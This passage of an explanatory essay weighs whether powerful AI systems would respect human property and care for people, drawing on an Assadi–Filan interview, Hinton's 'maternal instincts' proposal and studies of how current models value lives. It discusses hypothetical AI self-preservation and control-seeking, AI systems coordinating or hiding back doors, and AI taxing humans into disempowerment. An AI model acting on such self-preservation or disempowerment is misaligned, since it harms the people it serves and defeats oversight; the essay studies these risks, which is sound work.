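| They love their parents | Only if somebody builds in care for people and it lasts |
| They can't easily organise against the old | Perhaps, for as long as AI systems find it hard to trust one another |

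The first reason may apply to AI systems better than the sceptic allows. An AI system could want savings even if it never got tired. For example, Assadi describes a system that cares only about paperclips and could keep buying them with its savings long after people stopped paying for its work. But Filan points out that a company that built AI systems as workers would have little reason to make them want to retire. The company might also keep upgrading its systems so that they never became obsolete. Assadi replies that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too. Filan thinks this would be harder, because engineers can design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, while the brain didn't evolve to be.

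Assadi also has a good answer about coordination. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, for two reasons that economists have studied in wars and strikes. They may have private information that they can't reveal without weakening themselves, such as how strong they are. They may also be unable to promise credibly to keep a bargain. Two AI systems could show each other their code, but neural networks are so hard to interpret that this might prove little. They could jointly build a third system to enforce their agreement, but either might hide a back door in it.

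However, AI systems may not need much trust to take what people own. They could legally vote for a tax on land and energy that was trivial for any AI business but more than people could pay out of their savings, so people would slowly run out of money. Defenders of Assadi's view answer that stronger systems could then do the same to weaker ones, so the weaker ones would resist the tax. They also point out that the United States lets the Amish keep their land, although other farmers could make more money from it. But the Amish are American citizens who can vote and go to court, and people in this scenario could do neither effectively.

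Taxes on AI systems could also support people. A well-paid American gives up a good part of her income to support retirees she has never met. She pays because it is easier than breaking the law or moving abroad, not out of love for them. AI systems might put up with a small tax for people's benefit for the same reason, and supporting people could be very cheap by then. But a government makes the American pay. If AI systems ran the government, they would have to keep making each other pay, and they could agree to stop whenever most of them wanted to.

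### Aristocrats and animals

People might also lose control without any robbery or special tax. When the Industrial Revolution began, Europe's landowning aristocrats owned most of the capital and firmly controlled most governments. Owning capital was not enough to keep them in power, and within about two centuries they had become a minor political force nearly everywhere.

Landowners missed the best returns, which now came from factories, mines and railways rather than farmland. They could have sold land and invested in these, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. Founders and managers also knew far more about the firms than distant shareholders did. People who own today's companies could have the same trouble if AI systems start new companies that no human understands.

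Newcomers can dilute the old owners' share even by capturing a little wealth at a time. If they capture 1 percent of all wealth in each round of investment, the old owners' share halves after 69 rounds. If they capture 10 percent, it halves in fewer than seven. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

People can get richer while their share of the economy's wealth falls. Suppose the economy grows by 30 percent a year and people's investments by 25 percent. After 50 years, people's share would be only a seventh of what it was, but their wealth would have grown about 70,000 times. They could have very little say and still live extremely well, as long as the prices of land, energy and food had not risen faster than their wealth.

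Many descendants of the old nobility are still rich, but this is weaker evidence for the optimistic version than it seems, because people notice the families that kept their castles more than the ones that lost them. Revolutionaries in France and Russia killed nobles and took their land. Britain's Parliament never confiscated the great estates, but between 1894 and 1919 it raised the top rate of tax on inheritances from 8 to 40 percent, and many families had to sell. People who had fallen behind AI systems could not find a job or marry into a rich manufacturer's family, as aristocrats who lost everything could.

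Comparisons with animals are bleaker. People have little use for the work of wild animals and want the land they live on, so they take it. People keep farm animals alive only to eat them or use what they produce. Animals can't resist, and nobody stronger than people makes them stop. If AI systems were to people as people are to animals, the history of property among humans would be a poor guide to what to expect.

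Assadi replies with an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if we could explain the job and offer to pay. We don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, whereas AI systems can talk to people. Assadi adds that a man selling ice cream on a beach understands almost nothing about how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't seize his cart. In his view, people can take part in a property system as long as they understand its simple parts.

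The ability to communicate makes trade possible, but both sides also need something worth trading. Amazon leaves the ice cream seller alone partly because the police would come if it didn't. In the interview, Filan raises the case of pigs, which can't understand a contract but plainly don't want to die. People kill them anyway. If the fear of being next worked as Assadi says, people who expect powerful AI should stop eating pigs to set a good example for whatever comes after us. Filan observes that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat.

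Assadi gives two answers. The first is that pigs don't respect anyone else's right to life either. The second is that most people have never thought about how a stronger being might treat them, whereas AI systems will know that better ones are coming. The second answer is better, but it doesn't explain why people who have thought about it behave much like everyone else. Assadi says in the interview that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian.

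Dogs do much better than pigs in rich countries because people love dogs, though dogs are no better at making contracts and not obviously cleverer. Neither Assadi nor Filan wants to rely much on this example, but it suggests that how the weak are treated can depend more on what the powerful care about than on anything the weak have to offer.

### A mother and her baby

In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that companies should try to give AI systems "maternal instincts". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he thinks attempts to dominate it will fail. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother.

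His proposal would cover people who are left out of every bargain. Sesha Kittay's mother didn't need the hope of repayment, or the fear that the same could happen to her, to look after her daughter. A system that cared about people in this way would have no reason to prefer a surgeon to someone with late-stage dementia.

Hinton also thinks this care would last, because most AI systems that had it would not want to lose it. A loving mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her baby, because the baby might then die. A caring AI system could refuse to change itself for the same reason. But this argument does not cover changes that others make. Assadi thinks the first powerful systems will be easy to align with human wishes, but expects values to drift later as some kinds of AI system spread and others disappear. If caring for people takes any time or resources, the systems that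 spread fastest may be those that care less.

Evolution had a long time to produce maternal care, and a simple reason to do so. A child carries half of its mother's genes. Biologists express the reason with Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is what the relative gains and *c* is what the helper gives up, both counted in surviving offspring. For a mother and child, *r* is one half, so it pays to help whenever the child gains more than twice what the mother loses. Over millions of years this gave mammals hormones that prepare a mother for care, and babies whose cries are hard to ignore. For an AI system and a human, *r* is zero. Developers would have to supply through training what evolution supplied through descent.

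AI systems may be able to care about people to some degree. Assadi said on the AXRP podcast that Anthropic's model Claude already seems to love people, at least in how it behaves. Filan replied that this is little evidence about models from other companies and may not hold for much more capable systems. Today's models also have no power over the people they talk to, so being kind has never required them to give up much.

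Real mothers aren't a perfect model either. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has argued that human mothers evolved to need a lot of help, and that throughout history some have abandoned babies when they had none. Evolution favoured care that led to surviving descendants, which sick or disabled infants were often less likely to have. Most parents of disabled children love them deeply, but the father who wrote to Hitler to ask for his child's death shows that parenthood doesn't guarantee protection. Developers who copied maternal instinct too closely might also copy the conditions under which it fails.

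One mother of two who replied to Hinton online wrote that some nights exhaustion overrides her instinct, and that she has seen mothers use care as a cover for control. Engineers could presumably build a system that never gets tired, but it would be harder to build one that never confuses what people want with what is good for them. A small mistake in training might produce a system that acts like a smothering parent instead of a loving one. Another commenter suggested that cats are a better example than babies, since they get a more intelligent species to feed them for life, though the people who feed cats also decide when to neuter them.

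Children have protection besides their mothers' love. A grandmother, a teacher or a court can step in when a mother neglects her child. If AI systems held the power, the people in their care would have no outside authority to turn to when the systems made mistakes.

### What current models choose

Nobody can yet observe how AI systems would treat people completely in their power, but researchers can ask current models whom they would save. The answers are weak evidence about what much more powerful systems would do, though they give some idea of the norms models pick up from human writing and from their training.

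Some of those norms seem to disadvantage old people. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which eight models had to exclude one person from a group. They most often chose the artist or the elderly grandmother, on the grounds that these two were the least useful. This is the rule that grade A has reason to fear. But the test did not explicitly offer the models a lottery. The paper recommends that future versions offer one and swap the descriptions to find out how much age itself matters.

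In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who needed the same kidney. One had no unhealthy habits. The other had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. People and models held the second patient about equally responsible for the habit, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But most people gave the kidney to the first patient, while the models usually chose a lottery and called it unfair to decide by behaviour. Models that reasoned at length before answering agreed more with people about responsibility, but if anything they chose the lottery more often.

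Hosseini and colleagues did not vary age or disability, so their result doesn't count against the one about the grandmother. They also asked each model to play a person taking a survey, in ten sessions per version of the story. Still, the public relies heavily on blame when it judges who deserves help, and these models apparently didn't. They might respond to a healthy man of 30 who lived on other people's work more sympathetically than his neighbours would.

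Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, did vary age and disability. They asked nine models to choose whom to drive home on a snowy night, whom to rescue from the sea, whom to throw out of a sinking hot air balloon, and whom to hit with a car whose brakes had failed. The people differed in age (8, 35 or 70), disability, race, gender, looks, skin colour or clothes.

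The test covered each of the seven characteristics alone and in all 21 pairs. With 10 questions for each, five rounds and four situations, that made 5,600 answers per model and 50,400 in total. Every model showed biases. Models whose weights anyone can download tended to favour marginalised groups, while closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic tended to favour mainstream ones. This pattern suggests that much depends on who trains the model, but it combines disability with characteristics such as looks and race, so we can't tell from it how far a disabled person in particular would gain or lose. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

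Agreement with human judgement would not necessarily help the groups in question. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 invented accidents involving a self-driving car, which vary nine factors, including whether the potential victims are young or elderly. For each factor, the researchers measure how much it changes a model's choices on average. They then calculate the distance between the model and the human average as

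distance = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

where each *m* is the weight the model gives to a factor and each *h* is the weight people give to it. A smaller distance counts as better alignment. But in the original experiment, published in 2018, people around the world tended to spare the young rather than the old. A model that ignored age completely would therefore score worse than one that copied this preference, if the two were otherwise the same.

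Models also learn a good deal of prejudice about disability from human writing. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites several studies in which models rated a sentence as more negative or "toxic" just because it mentioned a disability. In hiring conversations that models wrote for *ABLEIST* (2025), some patronising patterns, such as treating a candidate as an inspiration instead of a qualified applicant, appeared 40 to 58 times more often when the candidate was disabled. A carer who thinks of disabled people as helpless or pitiable is likely to make bad decisions for them, even with good intentions, though neither finding shows that a model would let disabled people die.

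*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that large models have coherent values that emerge during training, not just verbal habits. The paper infers how much a model values different outcomes by having it choose between many pairs of them. According to Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the paper found that GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones, meaning that it was about indifferent between saving one Nigerian and saving 20 Americans. In a later test with a similar method, only one model, Grok 4 Fast, was roughly even-handed about both race and sex.

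Critics soon found that these figures depend on how the models are tested. When one critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. One of the paper's co-authors said that the exchange rates also moved much closer to one, meaning that lives were valued more equally, when models could reason before they answered. A model whose ranking of lives changes with the wording may have no settled prejudice against anyone, but that inconsistency also means nobody could count on it to protect them.
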